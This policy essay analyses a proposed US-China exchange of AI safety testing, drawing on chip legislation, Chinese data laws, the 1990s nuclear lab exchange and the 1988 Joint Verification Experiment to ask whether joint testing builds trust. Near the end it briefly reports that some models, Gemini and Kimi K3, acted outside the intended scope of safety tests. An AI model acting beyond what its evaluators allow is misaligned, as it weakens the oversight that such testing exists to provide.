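The main China bills before Congress concern chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House leaders of both parties want to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal, the updated AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its version of the bill by 219 votes to 206 in July, but that the Senate had not yet begun to debate one.

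Restrictions on chips would still allow American and Chinese testers to compare scores, but they could complicate a test on advanced American chips in Singapore if Chinese staff operated the machines from Shanghai. Another bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, would keep Chinese AI out of federal agencies. Members of both parties introduced it in June 2025 (The Independent, *Bipartisan bill seeks to ban Chinese AI from federal agencies*, 2025). Any such law would need an exemption for testing, or CAISI could not run the Chinese models it is supposed to examine.

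Talks also have supporters in Congress. In September, 29 House Democrats asked the administration for a "sustained and substantive" dialogue with China on AI risks, according to Anews' *US House Democrats urge Trump administration for AI diplomacy with China* (2026). Opinion does not follow party lines. In Semafor's *Debatable*, published after the May summit, Republican senator James Lankford supported talks, while Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal thought they would probably involve theft of intellectual property.

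Democrats will take control of both chambers in January. They have promised to investigate chip sales to China, so a testing agreement could reach Congress during hearings on how American technology got there.

The administration has its own divisions. An official told Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, that Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, were "the point guys on China". But CAISI belongs to the department of Howard Lutnick, who has called Chinese models "adversary AI". The Straits Times reports that Bessent had spoken of differences between his department and Lutnick's over chip restrictions, but played them down after the Shenzhen summit. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. Lutnick may be reluctant to lend his testers to Bessent's project while his record on China is under scrutiny,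 although no dispute between them over testing has become public.

Trump could overrule either man, but his own position is hard to predict. In September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, before meeting Xi, he wrote "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). By November he was announcing "joint guardrails" with China. These statements can be consistent, since a deal between two leaders is not global regulation. But if an exchange depended on Trump's support and had no basis in law, he could easily end it.

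Opponents can quote Bessent, who has called Chinese models "dangerous". He also told a House committee that they "steal" from American ones and that it mattered whether "the good guys or the bad guys" had AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. His description of the models is a good argument for testing them, but it is harder to explain why the United States should then help Chinese institutions get better at testing.

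### The Nvidia affair

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, has faced allegations of helping China obtain restricted chips.

Beijing denies that the woman was a spy (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*). Huang says he did not believe she was one and gave her no confidential information. Republican committee chairmen questioned him for nearly 12 hours on 1 December and were unconvinced. One of them, Brian Mast, accused him of "willful blindness" to national security (WXXI News, 2026, *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security*). The senior Democrat on Mast's committee, Gregory Meeks, plans public hearings once his party takes over.

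None of this involved model testing, and Bessent said the allegations did not come up between Trump and Xi. The affair could still affect testers because legislators have generalized from it. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House China committee, argued that "every Chinese national can be pressured" by the Communist Party, according to CBS News' *Transcript* (2026). If officials accepted that argument, they would treat any friendship between an American tester and a Chinese one as a security problem, even if the test was harmless.

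After this affair, Chinese researchers might also reasonably worry that getting to know an American counterpart could lead to an accusation of spying.

### Chinese laws and suspicion of containment

China's rules leave its testers uncertain about what they may share. The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, forbids people to pass secrets to foreigners without approval, and officials decide what counts as secret. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires a government security assessment before "important data" can leave the country. Since 2023 the counter-espionage law has also covered data that bear on national security but are not formally secret. Logs from a public benchmark probably fall outside these laws, but logs of a model attacking a copy of a Chinese power company's network might not.

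Another rule limits what the Shanghai team could share from hacking tests. Since September 2021, China has banned people from giving details of an unpublished flaw in a software or hardware product to any foreign organisation except the product's maker. If a model found a new flaw in American software during a parallel test, the Shanghai team could tell the software's maker but not CAISI. The teams could reduce this problem by testing models only on flaws that are already public, or on small programs they write themselves.

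Several agencies could delay an exchange by not approving it. The Cyberspace Administration runs the data assessments, the commerce ministry controls technology exports, and the Ministry of State Security investigates spying. He Lifeng does not direct the Cyberspace Administration or the Ministry of State Security. An instruction from Xi would probably secure their approval, but it would have to name the exchange, because a general call for cooperation would give a cautious official little protection if something went wrong.

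Beijing has long suspected that American talk of safety is meant to keep China behind. In May Bessent said the United States would put "US best practices, US values" into the planned guardrails and "roll those out to the world", according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. Chinese officials could therefore reasonably doubt that his November offer to "exchange" best practices meant an equal trade. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Lim and Kok that China considers Washington's "zero sum" mindset the main problem in the competition.

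The timing of American actions has not helped. On 8 September, 12 days before Bessent met He in New York, the NSA and two other agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. The Commerce Department tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen summit. It then put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List on 23 November, four days before the planned AI session. Xiao had asked both governments in September to avoid new sanctions immediately before a dialogue.

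The Chinese Foreign Ministry also rejected American companies' calls to slow down AI development that month and warned against "fear-mongering", Curi and Caputo report. The ministry objected to a slower pace, so its statement doesn't rule out comparing tests. But it would fit badly with an agreement to delay releases after bad test results, because such delays would slow companies down.

### The exchange between nuclear laboratories

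American and Chinese nuclear weapons scientists once cooperated under many of the protections that people now propose for AI. Their contacts began well before the official programme. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes Chinese delegations touring American laboratories in the 1970s. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, gave a talk at Fudan University in 1980, and his Chinese host invited him back. Agnew agreed on condition that he could see China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur, which he later visited as a private citizen. With his hosts' permission, he took rock samples home and gave them to Los Alamos to analyse. According to AFSA, the American diplomats' association, what Americans learned on such visits about the site's geology and tunnels later helped Washington estimate the power of Chinese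 weapons.

The official exchange dates from July 1994, when Robert Einhorn of the State Department asked the Energy Department to arrange scientific contacts that would support arms control. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) describes how scientists from the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories met counterparts from the academy that designs China's nuclear weapons and from a civilian nuclear institute. They wanted to develop technology for arms control, find ways to share information about nuclear sites without exposing secrets, and build lasting professional relationships. Each side paid for its own contribution.

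The exchange was formally unofficial, and no government officials took part in the meetings. But an American group from six agencies, including the Defense Department and the National Security Council, gave policy guidance and reviewed the results. The Chinese weapons academy needed approval from a government defence commission.

The largest project was a demonstration, scheduled for July 1998 outside Beijing, of how to guard and account for nuclear material. The Chinese supplied the vault, the material and the measuring equipment, and the Americans supplied sensors, an alarm computer and accounting software. In another project, which resembles a parallel test of an AI model, scientists used the same sample problems to compare their methods for tracing airborne particles back to a source.

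At a workshop in August 1997, American scientists explained how they help their government control nuclear exports. Eighteen people from the Chinese weapons academy travelled 28 hours to attend. One academy representative concluded that the Chinese government "has to listen to us". The American embassy called the workshop its "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear industry.

Chinese institutes also refused some proposals. In 1996 the Americans suggested jointly studying ground vibrations from mining, which monitors can confuse with nuclear tests. The institute that had run China's tests declined because the data might reveal how powerful past explosions had been. The fear was reasonable, given what the Americans had learned at Lop Nur.

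The exchange ended in a political crisis that had begun over other issues. In 1998 the House set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, partly to investigate whether two American satellite makers had given technology to China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer to China*. The committee widened its inquiry to the weapons laboratories and published its report on 25 May 1999. According to Physics World's *US nuclear labs step up security* (1999), Cox said China had obtained secret information about every weapon in the American arsenal. The committee's report also suggested that weapons scientists had met without proper controls during the exchange.

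Washington then cancelled the programme, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014). The Cox report was the main cause but might not have been the only obstacle. Two weeks before the report appeared, Beijing had suspended official arms-control talks because American aircraft had bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

There is good evidence that China stole nuclear secrets. In April 1999 American intelligence agencies concluded that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage and that this "probably accelerated" its work on future weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2000). Two senior Energy Department officials gave the Senate conflicting assessments of the damage, and the Cox Committee relied heavily on the more alarming one, according to *House Report on Spying Leans Toward Dire Side* (Los Angeles Times).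 Energy Secretary Bill Richardson said there was no evidence of a "wholesale" loss, according to the Arms Control Association.

The case against the exchange itself is much weaker. The most serious alleged theft concerned the W88, an advanced American warhead, but the Chinese document that alerted investigators to it was dated 1988, six years before the exchange began. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* adds that the exchange had elaborate controls from the start. *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), a Stanford University assessment, has separate chapters criticising the committee's use of evidence and its allegations of nuclear theft.

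Hecker, who led Los Alamos and promoted the exchange, argues that China's nuclear programme owed more to its own scientists than Americans like to believe. He and Prindle were both involved, so their accounts are not independent, but the date of the W88 document does not depend on either account.

The FBI's best-known suspect, the Los Alamos physicist Wen Ho Lee, spent nine months in jail before the espionage case against him collapsed. He pleaded guilty in 2000 to one count of mishandling classified information.

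That did not bring the exchange back. *Technical cooperation on nuclear security between the United States and China* (2011) describes how American and Chinese specialists later worked together on securing civilian nuclear material, and Stanford ran a separate programme on nuclear risks from 2014 to 2020 (Brandt and Hecker, *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*, 2023). But in 2014 the physicist Hui Zhang was still proposing that the weapons laboratories resume their exchange, starting with its less sensitive activities.

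### Protecting an arrangement from its critics

The laboratories' narrow written purpose gave the Chinese institutes grounds for refusing projects. But by 1998 the list of current and proposed projects had grown to include reactor safety, nuclear waste and cleaner coal. Each may have been worthwhile, but together they made the exchange harder to explain to a suspicious committee. An AI agreement could list the permitted models, tests and laboratories, as the sample clause for recognising results does, and require both governments to approve any addition.

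Security review before each meeting is necessary, but it did not protect the laboratories from political criticism. They had elaborate controls, yet the Cox report suggested that they did not. Review would be more persuasive if someone with no stake in the exchange conducted it and kept a record that Congress could inspect. The FBI's role under the Wolf Amendment is a useful model because few legislators would accuse the bureau of wanting closer ties with China.

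Legislators also need to hear about an exchange before they learn of it through a scandal. The group that oversaw the laboratories came entirely from the executive branch, so no member of Congress shared responsibility for its decisions. Before the first AI test, the administration could brief members of the commerce, intelligence and China committees from both parties, including the incoming Democratic chairs. It could also brief the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen House members from both parties. These briefings would make it harder for opponents to claim that officials had hidden the programme, though they wouldn't turn opponents into supporters.

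Publishing the results would protect the exchange from rumours of secret deals, because outsiders could see what the two sides had shared, but it would also give nationalists on each side new material. NASA could defend its 2019 contact with China partly because everybody would get the findings. Doing the same for AI would require CAISI to start publishing evaluations again and Beijing to accept the risk of embarrassing headlines about a Chinese model.

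Testing models that are already public is probably the best protection. Neither team can steal an open-weight model, and American export rules don't cover its published files. Chinese institutes would have less reason to fear the secrecy laws if the tasks were public too. The remaining risk is what the testers say to each other.

### The case that this is not enough

Opponents can reply that all these measures control documents, while the most valuable things a visitor learns are often not written down. For example, Agnew had permission to visit Lop Nur and take the rocks, which his hosts probably thought were harmless. American specialists still used such information to learn about Chinese weapons. A Chinese tester could likewise learn what worried Washington from an American's questions.

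Critics also doubt that publication makes cooperation safe. In December 2025 FDD (2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, summarised a congressional report on research funded by the Energy Department. According to the report, American and Chinese scholars wrote more than 4,300 such papers on nuclear-related technologies between June 2023 and June 2025, and about half had Chinese authors with military or industrial affiliations. The critics argue that this research helped China's military build-up even though it was open. The count does not measure how much any paper helped a weapons programme, but it shows how common such links were and explains why a promise to publish would not reassure the critics.

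Chinese law supports another of their objections. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist the state's intelligence work. A scientist in Shanghai could sincerely promise to use an American method only for safety, but could not be sure of keeping that promise if the security ministry asked for the method. American reviewers can check what is sent to Shanghai, but they cannot control how it is used there.

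Successful help can become a problem later. China built its export control system in the 1990s under American pressure and with American technical advice. It now uses that system to threaten restrictions on rare earths, which American industry needs, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026). If Chinese testing improved, the military might also use the tests to choose the most effective hacking model.

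These arguments are strong against staff visits and sharing unpublished elicitation methods, but weaker against exchanging sealed scores on public tasks. The two teams could do this by email and copy every message to the reviewers. If Congress later demanded all the emails, officials could hand them over without revealing any secrets. Opponents might still object that any official contact makes Beijing look like a responsible partner, and no security procedure would address that objection.

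## Judging whether shared testing builds trust or only signals it

Supporters of an exchange often hope that joint testing would make the two governments trust each other more. Trust here means a changed belief about what the other side will do, such as a belief that it is more likely to report a bad result honestly. A signal is an act meant to change that belief. Signals can mislead, so a government may come to trust a rival that has not become more honest.

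### Which acts are informative

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd calls a state trustworthy if it would rather return cooperation than exploit it. Its rival cannot observe that preference and must infer it from the state's actions. An action is evidence of trustworthiness only if an untrustworthy state would have been less likely to take it.

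An act can distinguish a sincere state from an insincere one only if it is harder for the insincere state. Sending a delegation to Geneva is equally easy for both. Publishing a result that embarrasses one of its own developers is harder for a state that joined mainly to improve its companies' reputation. James Fearon's article *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) also distinguishes losses that a state bears whatever happens from losses that it bears only if it breaks its word. A government that builds a laboratory for joint tests has spent the money even if it later cheats. If it publicly promises to release all its scores on 1 March, it suffers a loss only if it fails to do so.

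In an invented example, a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is sincere about sharing tests. The table shows the government's updated estimate after each of four things the rival might do.

| What the rival does | Chance if sincere | Chance if insincere | Belief that it is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joins talks | 90% | 80% | 33% |
| Stays away from talks | 10% | 20% | 18% |
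| Publishes a result that embarrasses its own developer | 60% | 10% | 72% |
| Has such a result but does not publish it | 40% | 90% | 16% |

These figures can be derived from a hypothetical group of 1,000 such rivals, 300 of them sincere. If all are invited to talks, 270 sincere rivals and 560 insincere ones accept, so about 33% of those that accept (270 of 830) are sincere. If all have an embarrassing result, 180 sincere rivals and 70 insincere ones publish it, so 72% of those that publish (180 of 250) are sincere.

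About 15 rounds of talks would raise the belief as much as one such publication if each decision to attend were independent. But whatever made an insincere state attend the first round would probably make it attend the rest, so 15 rounds might reveal little more than one.

Even a strong signal can lose its value once everybody knows it works. An insincere rival could look for a mildly embarrassing result about an old model and publish that. If this raised its chance of publishing from 10% to 40%, an observer who saw the publication should be only 39% confident that the rival was sincere.

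Nobody can measure these probabilities for Washington or Beijing. The calculation is still useful because officials who attempt it must decide beforehand what they would expect from an insincere partner. The agreement that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on military AI is weak evidence of sincerity, because a leader who planned to ignore it would have had little reason to refuse it. Bessent said that competition would not affect the agreement, according to Cyprus Mail's *Trump and Xi agreed that military AI decisions ‘should involve humans’* (2026), and he may be right.

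### The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988

The United States and the Soviet Union tested together to settle a dispute about measurement. In 1974 they signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT. Neither had ratified it by 1988, though both had said they would respect the limit.

American experts estimated the size of Soviet explosions from seismic waves recorded outside the Soviet Union. The State Department put the uncertainty at a factor of two, so 95% of estimates for a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Lamb (1988) explains in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods* that a single 300-kiloton explosion therefore had one chance in 40 of appearing to comply with the 150-kiloton limit, and two such explosions had one chance in 1,600 of both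 appearing to comply.

The Reagan administration accused Moscow of a "likely violation". *Verifying a Nuclear Test Ban* (1988), a paper for a scientific colloquium, calls that claim "demonstrably false". It quotes Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which reported that statistical studies of Soviet tests had found a pattern consistent with the limit.

Part of the disagreement came from a difference in geology. The ground under Nevada weakens some seismic waves more than the ground under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan does, so an explosion in Kazakhstan looked larger than an equal one in Nevada. Anyone who applied the Nevada formula to a test in Kazakhstan would overestimate its size and could mistake the difference in geology for cheating. *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves*, which examined large Soviet tests from 1976 to 1982, confirmed that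 this bias was large.

From 1983 the administration promoted a method that measured the explosion on site. In the American version, CORRTEX, technicians lower a cable into the ground near the bomb and send electrical pulses down it. The explosion's shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and each pulse bounces back from the crushed end. The timing of the echoes shows how far the shock has travelled. A larger explosion drives a faster shock. In the simple model Lamb describes, doubling the explosive force raises the shock's speed at a given distance by about 41% very close to the bomb.

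The method requires visitors to know the local rock and work very near the weapon, because the shock has a simple relation to the size of the explosion only at short range. In the same model, the shock from a 150-kiloton explosion starts to lose that relation after about 20 metres in granite and 37 metres in wet tuff, a soft volcanic rock.

The main worry about secrets was that the CORRTEX cable, being so close to the bomb, might pick up electrical signals from the device itself. Either side could worry about this at its own site. The administration argued that CORRTEX would measure the explosion's force without revealing anything else of value. The most revealing alternative, chemical analysis of the debris, could expose the bomb's design, so negotiators seldom considered it.

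In 1987 both governments sent senior specialists from their weapons laboratories to Geneva to help the diplomats. The two sides agreed that each could use its own equipment to measure one explosion in each country, each planned to be between 100 and 150 kilotons. Foreign ministers signed the agreement in Moscow in May 1988.

The first test took place in Nevada on 17 August and the second near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September. Scientists from both countries attended each test and measured its force with their own on-site methods. According to a White House statement issued on the day of the Nevada test (Reagan Library, 1988), the United States hoped to give the Soviet Union the information it needed to accept routine use of CORRTEX.

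In another statement, issued after the second explosion, the White House said the experiments had demonstrated the "effectiveness and nonintrusiveness" of its method (Reagan Library, 1988). Neither statement includes a measurement. The seismologists Lynn Sykes and Göran Ekström later estimated the Soviet explosion's force from distant recordings and got a figure close to the on-site ones. Their finding suggests that distant recordings, the older method Washington had wanted to replace, could work well once experts had allowed for the rock, so the experiment partly vindicated that method.

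Negotiators then wrote new verification rules that gave each side the right to take on-site measurements of any test planned to exceed 50 kilotons. The host could fit devices to the visitors' cables to block unwanted signals. Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed the rules in June 1990. The Senate approved the treaty and a companion treaty on peaceful explosions 98 to 0 in September, and both took effect in December.

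By then the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test, on 24 October 1990, so the United States never used CORRTEX on a Soviet test under the treaty. The experiment helped end a 16-year dispute, but the cables did almost nothing to enforce the limit.

The Soviet decision to take part was probably informative in Kydd's sense. An explosion of known size would help American experts reinterpret their recordings of earlier tests at the same site. Lamb reports that calibrating the site could cut the uncertainty in size estimates to a factor of 1.3, down from a factor of two, or about 1.5 with the best methods then available. A government that had secretly broken the limit many times would have had good reason to refuse. An AI exercise could have a similar effect if it let each side recheck scores that the other had already published, such as the differing American and Chinese results for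 DeepSeek R1-0528.

### When rivals have shared safety technology

The 1988 experiment helped two rivals measure weapons. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studied cases in which one state might help another make its weapons safer. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), he argues that the outcome depends heavily on how complex the technology is.

A state can share a simple device by describing the general idea, so sharing it depends mostly on whether its leaders want to. Sharing a complex device requires specialists to pass on practical knowledge that is not in any document, and they may also have to discuss the weapon it protects. Governments are more likely to allow that if their specialists already know and trust one another.

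The permissive action links that Washington described to Moscow were early, simple warhead locks. After the Cold War, American and Russian laboratories worked together much more closely on warhead safety. But Washington did not share its more advanced locks with China in the 1990s or with Pakistan after 2001, even though it gave Pakistan other help with nuclear security.

These are only a few cases, and the United States was the potential supplier in all of them. Trust between specialists also tends to be higher when relations between their governments are good, so the two causes are hard to separate. But the argument fits AI testing well. A list of sampling settings is easy to describe in an email, but a method for getting the most out of an AI agent may depend on the judgement of the people who use it, and they may not be able to explain the method without discussing the model.

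The Joint Verification Experiment is a partial exception. It was technically demanding and took visitors close to live weapons, yet it was the first time that scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories had met and worked together. They managed it because their leaders wanted a treaty and the task was narrow. However, neither side had to teach the other how to build anything.

### Habits, a thaw or a show

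Many participants thought the contact mattered more than the measurements. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet team in Nevada, said the main result was "the chance for interpersonal communications with the American nuclear physicists". The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* also quotes Evgeny Avrorin, scientific director of a Soviet weapons laboratory, who remembered both sides building trust step by step. Mikhailov became Russia's minister of atomic energy in 1992, so at least one tester later had the power to act on what he had learned.

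American and Russian participants agree that cooperation between their weapons laboratories began with the experiment. They are not neutral, though, and those who came home suspicious are less likely to appear in an anniversary account. Such ties can also last, and Brandt and Hecker report that Stanford's later programme with Chinese nuclear specialists built on long relationships between scientists.

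The order of events supports a less hopeful reading, in which political relations improved first and the testing followed. Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and stopped Soviet nuclear tests for 19 months. In December 1987 he and Reagan signed a treaty abolishing a class of missiles. The joint explosions came the next summer, and the Center for Nonproliferation Studies itself calls them "a product of the thaw". Similarly, Hecker writes that American and Chinese scientific cooperation followed the political opening of the early 1970s.

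One episode complicates that order. In July 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, began installing seismic stations around the Soviet test site with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. According to *Verifying a Nuclear Test Ban*, American scientists had never before been allowed into the country to verify arms control. The US government was still refusing to join Gorbachev's pause in testing. The private specialists therefore acted before their own government did, though they still needed Soviet permission.

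Worsening relations are a better test of how much professional ties can do. In 2016 China and the United States jointly opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing. NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, says strategic competition has since "derailed official engagement" on nuclear security. Experts still met at the centre in July 2026, as they had several times since 2018. Their ties survived but could not keep the governments talking. The laboratory exchange of the 1990s had also ended when politics turned against it.

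The thaw probably explains when rivals start testing together, and ties between specialists help explain how much they accomplish. This suggests that AI testers cannot repair relations between Washington and Beijing. But if leaders want an agreement, testers who already know each other could put it into practice much sooner.

A more cynical reading is that governments cooperate for show or to gather intelligence, and the events of 1988 offer some support for this too. *Verifying a Nuclear Test Ban* accuses the Reagan administration of trying to delay a complete test ban as long as possible. In its statement on the Nevada explosion, the White House said the United States had to keep testing as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. A joint experiment let the administration appear cooperative without giving up testing. Better measurements also helped each side judge how powerful the other's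 warheads were.

But selfish motives did not make the measurements false. Each side had its own equipment at both sites, so it did not have to trust the other's figures or motives. AI testers would have similar protection if each side submitted sealed scores for the same open-weight model. Selfish motives are a bigger problem in exchanges where one side just describes what it does, because a government that wanted only to look responsible could give an impressive presentation.

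### Reducing suspicion without trust

An exchange could be worthwhile even if it did not make either government trust the other more. Diplomats call this kind of voluntary, non-binding step a confidence-building measure. It is meant to reduce each side's uncertainty about what the other is doing, so that neither mistakes an accident or a routine act for an attack.

War on the Rocks (2026) applies this idea to the new AI dialogue, which has no means of enforcement or verification. The article's Cold War examples include the 1963 hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union, which Washington used to avoid miscalculation during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973, and the two countries' 1972 agreement on preventing incidents at sea.

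Shared tests could reduce suspicion in the same way. If American and Chinese testers knew that their scores for the same model usually differed by six points, they would not treat a six-point gap as evidence of lying, and they would notice an unusual gap sooner. Before 1988, American officials lacked an agreed measure of how much the rock in Kazakhstan changed a seismic reading, and they drew stronger conclusions than the readings supported.

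Confidence-building measures are easy to abandon. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing information about its military forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement. War on the Rocks also warns that negotiating can become an end in itself. For example, American and Chinese officials could spend years on a shared glossary of AI risks without ever comparing test results.

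Shared testing can also make officials overconfident. A state that planned to cheat on one important closed model could behave perfectly in dozens of tests on open-weight models, where the other side would catch any cheating. Its good record would be evidence that its testers were competent and that it was honest when the other side could check, but much weaker evidence of what it would do when nobody could. Officials should therefore not treat trust earned on open-weight models as a reason to drop checks on closed ones.

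### Signs that an exchange has changed conduct

No public evidence shows that American and Chinese government testers have exchanged methods, so there is no change in conduct to judge yet. The Straits Times reports that Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. A joint statement that mentioned testing would be the first of its kind, but it would be little stronger as a signal than an agreement to talk.

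According to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026), little immediate progress is likely, but talks could prepare for more serious coordination. To judge whether the talks have done so, officials would need to look for acts that an insincere partner would probably avoid. The table lists some of these acts, with an innocent or cynical explanation for each sign of trust.

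| Subject | Sign of growing trust | Sign against it | What else could explain the good sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | A government publishes a bad result about its own country's model | It publishes bad results only about the rival's models | The result was about to leak |
| Corrections | Testers change a test after the rival finds a fault, and say so | The same fault appears in the next round | They had already found it themselves |
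| Rechecking | A government repeats fewer of the rival's tests, though it could repeat them all | It still repeats every test after many rounds of agreement | It is short of staff or money |
| Incidents | A government reports a dangerous incident before journalists do | The rival learns of it from the news | Journalists had already asked about it |
| Political strain | A planned round goes ahead after new sanctions | One side cancels it to punish the other | Both leaders need a success |
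| Releases | A developer delays a model after a warning from the rival's testers | It releases the model without answering the warning | Its own tests had found the same danger |

How much a government rechecks its rival's results is probably the best measure of trust itself, because a government that believes its rival will report honestly has less reason to repeat the work. If Washington began by rerunning all 200 tasks under the sample clause for recognising results and reran only the minimum of 40 after two years, that drop would be stronger evidence of confidence than public statements. The number should not fall to zero, since a partner that expected no checks would have less reason to stay honest.

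Incident reports could come sooner than any of the others. The German Marshall Fund lists Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K3 among the models that have acted outside the intended scope of safety tests, so Washington and Beijing may both have something embarrassing to report. An early warning from either government about a model from its own country would be informative, because a government that cared only about its image would wait.

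A change in conduct could also have nothing to do with the exchange. CAISI might resume publishing its evaluations because Congress told it to, and the Cyberspace Administration might test more seriously because Chinese leaders had become more worried. To tell whether the exchange caused a change, each side could record how the other behaves before the first round, then compare later changes in subjects that the exchange covers with changes in subjects that it does not. Suppose the exchange covered hacking but not biology. If Chinese institutes then began to report all their failed runs in hacking tests but not in biology tests, the exchange would be a likely cause. If they began to do so in both, a change of policy in Beijing would be a better explanation.

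Before each round, the American and Chinese teams could also write down how likely they thought the other was to report every run, meet the deadline and admit any mistakes. After several rounds, each government could compare its team's forecasts with what happened. If the forecasts became more favourable but no more accurate, the exchange would have produced goodwill that the other side had not earned.
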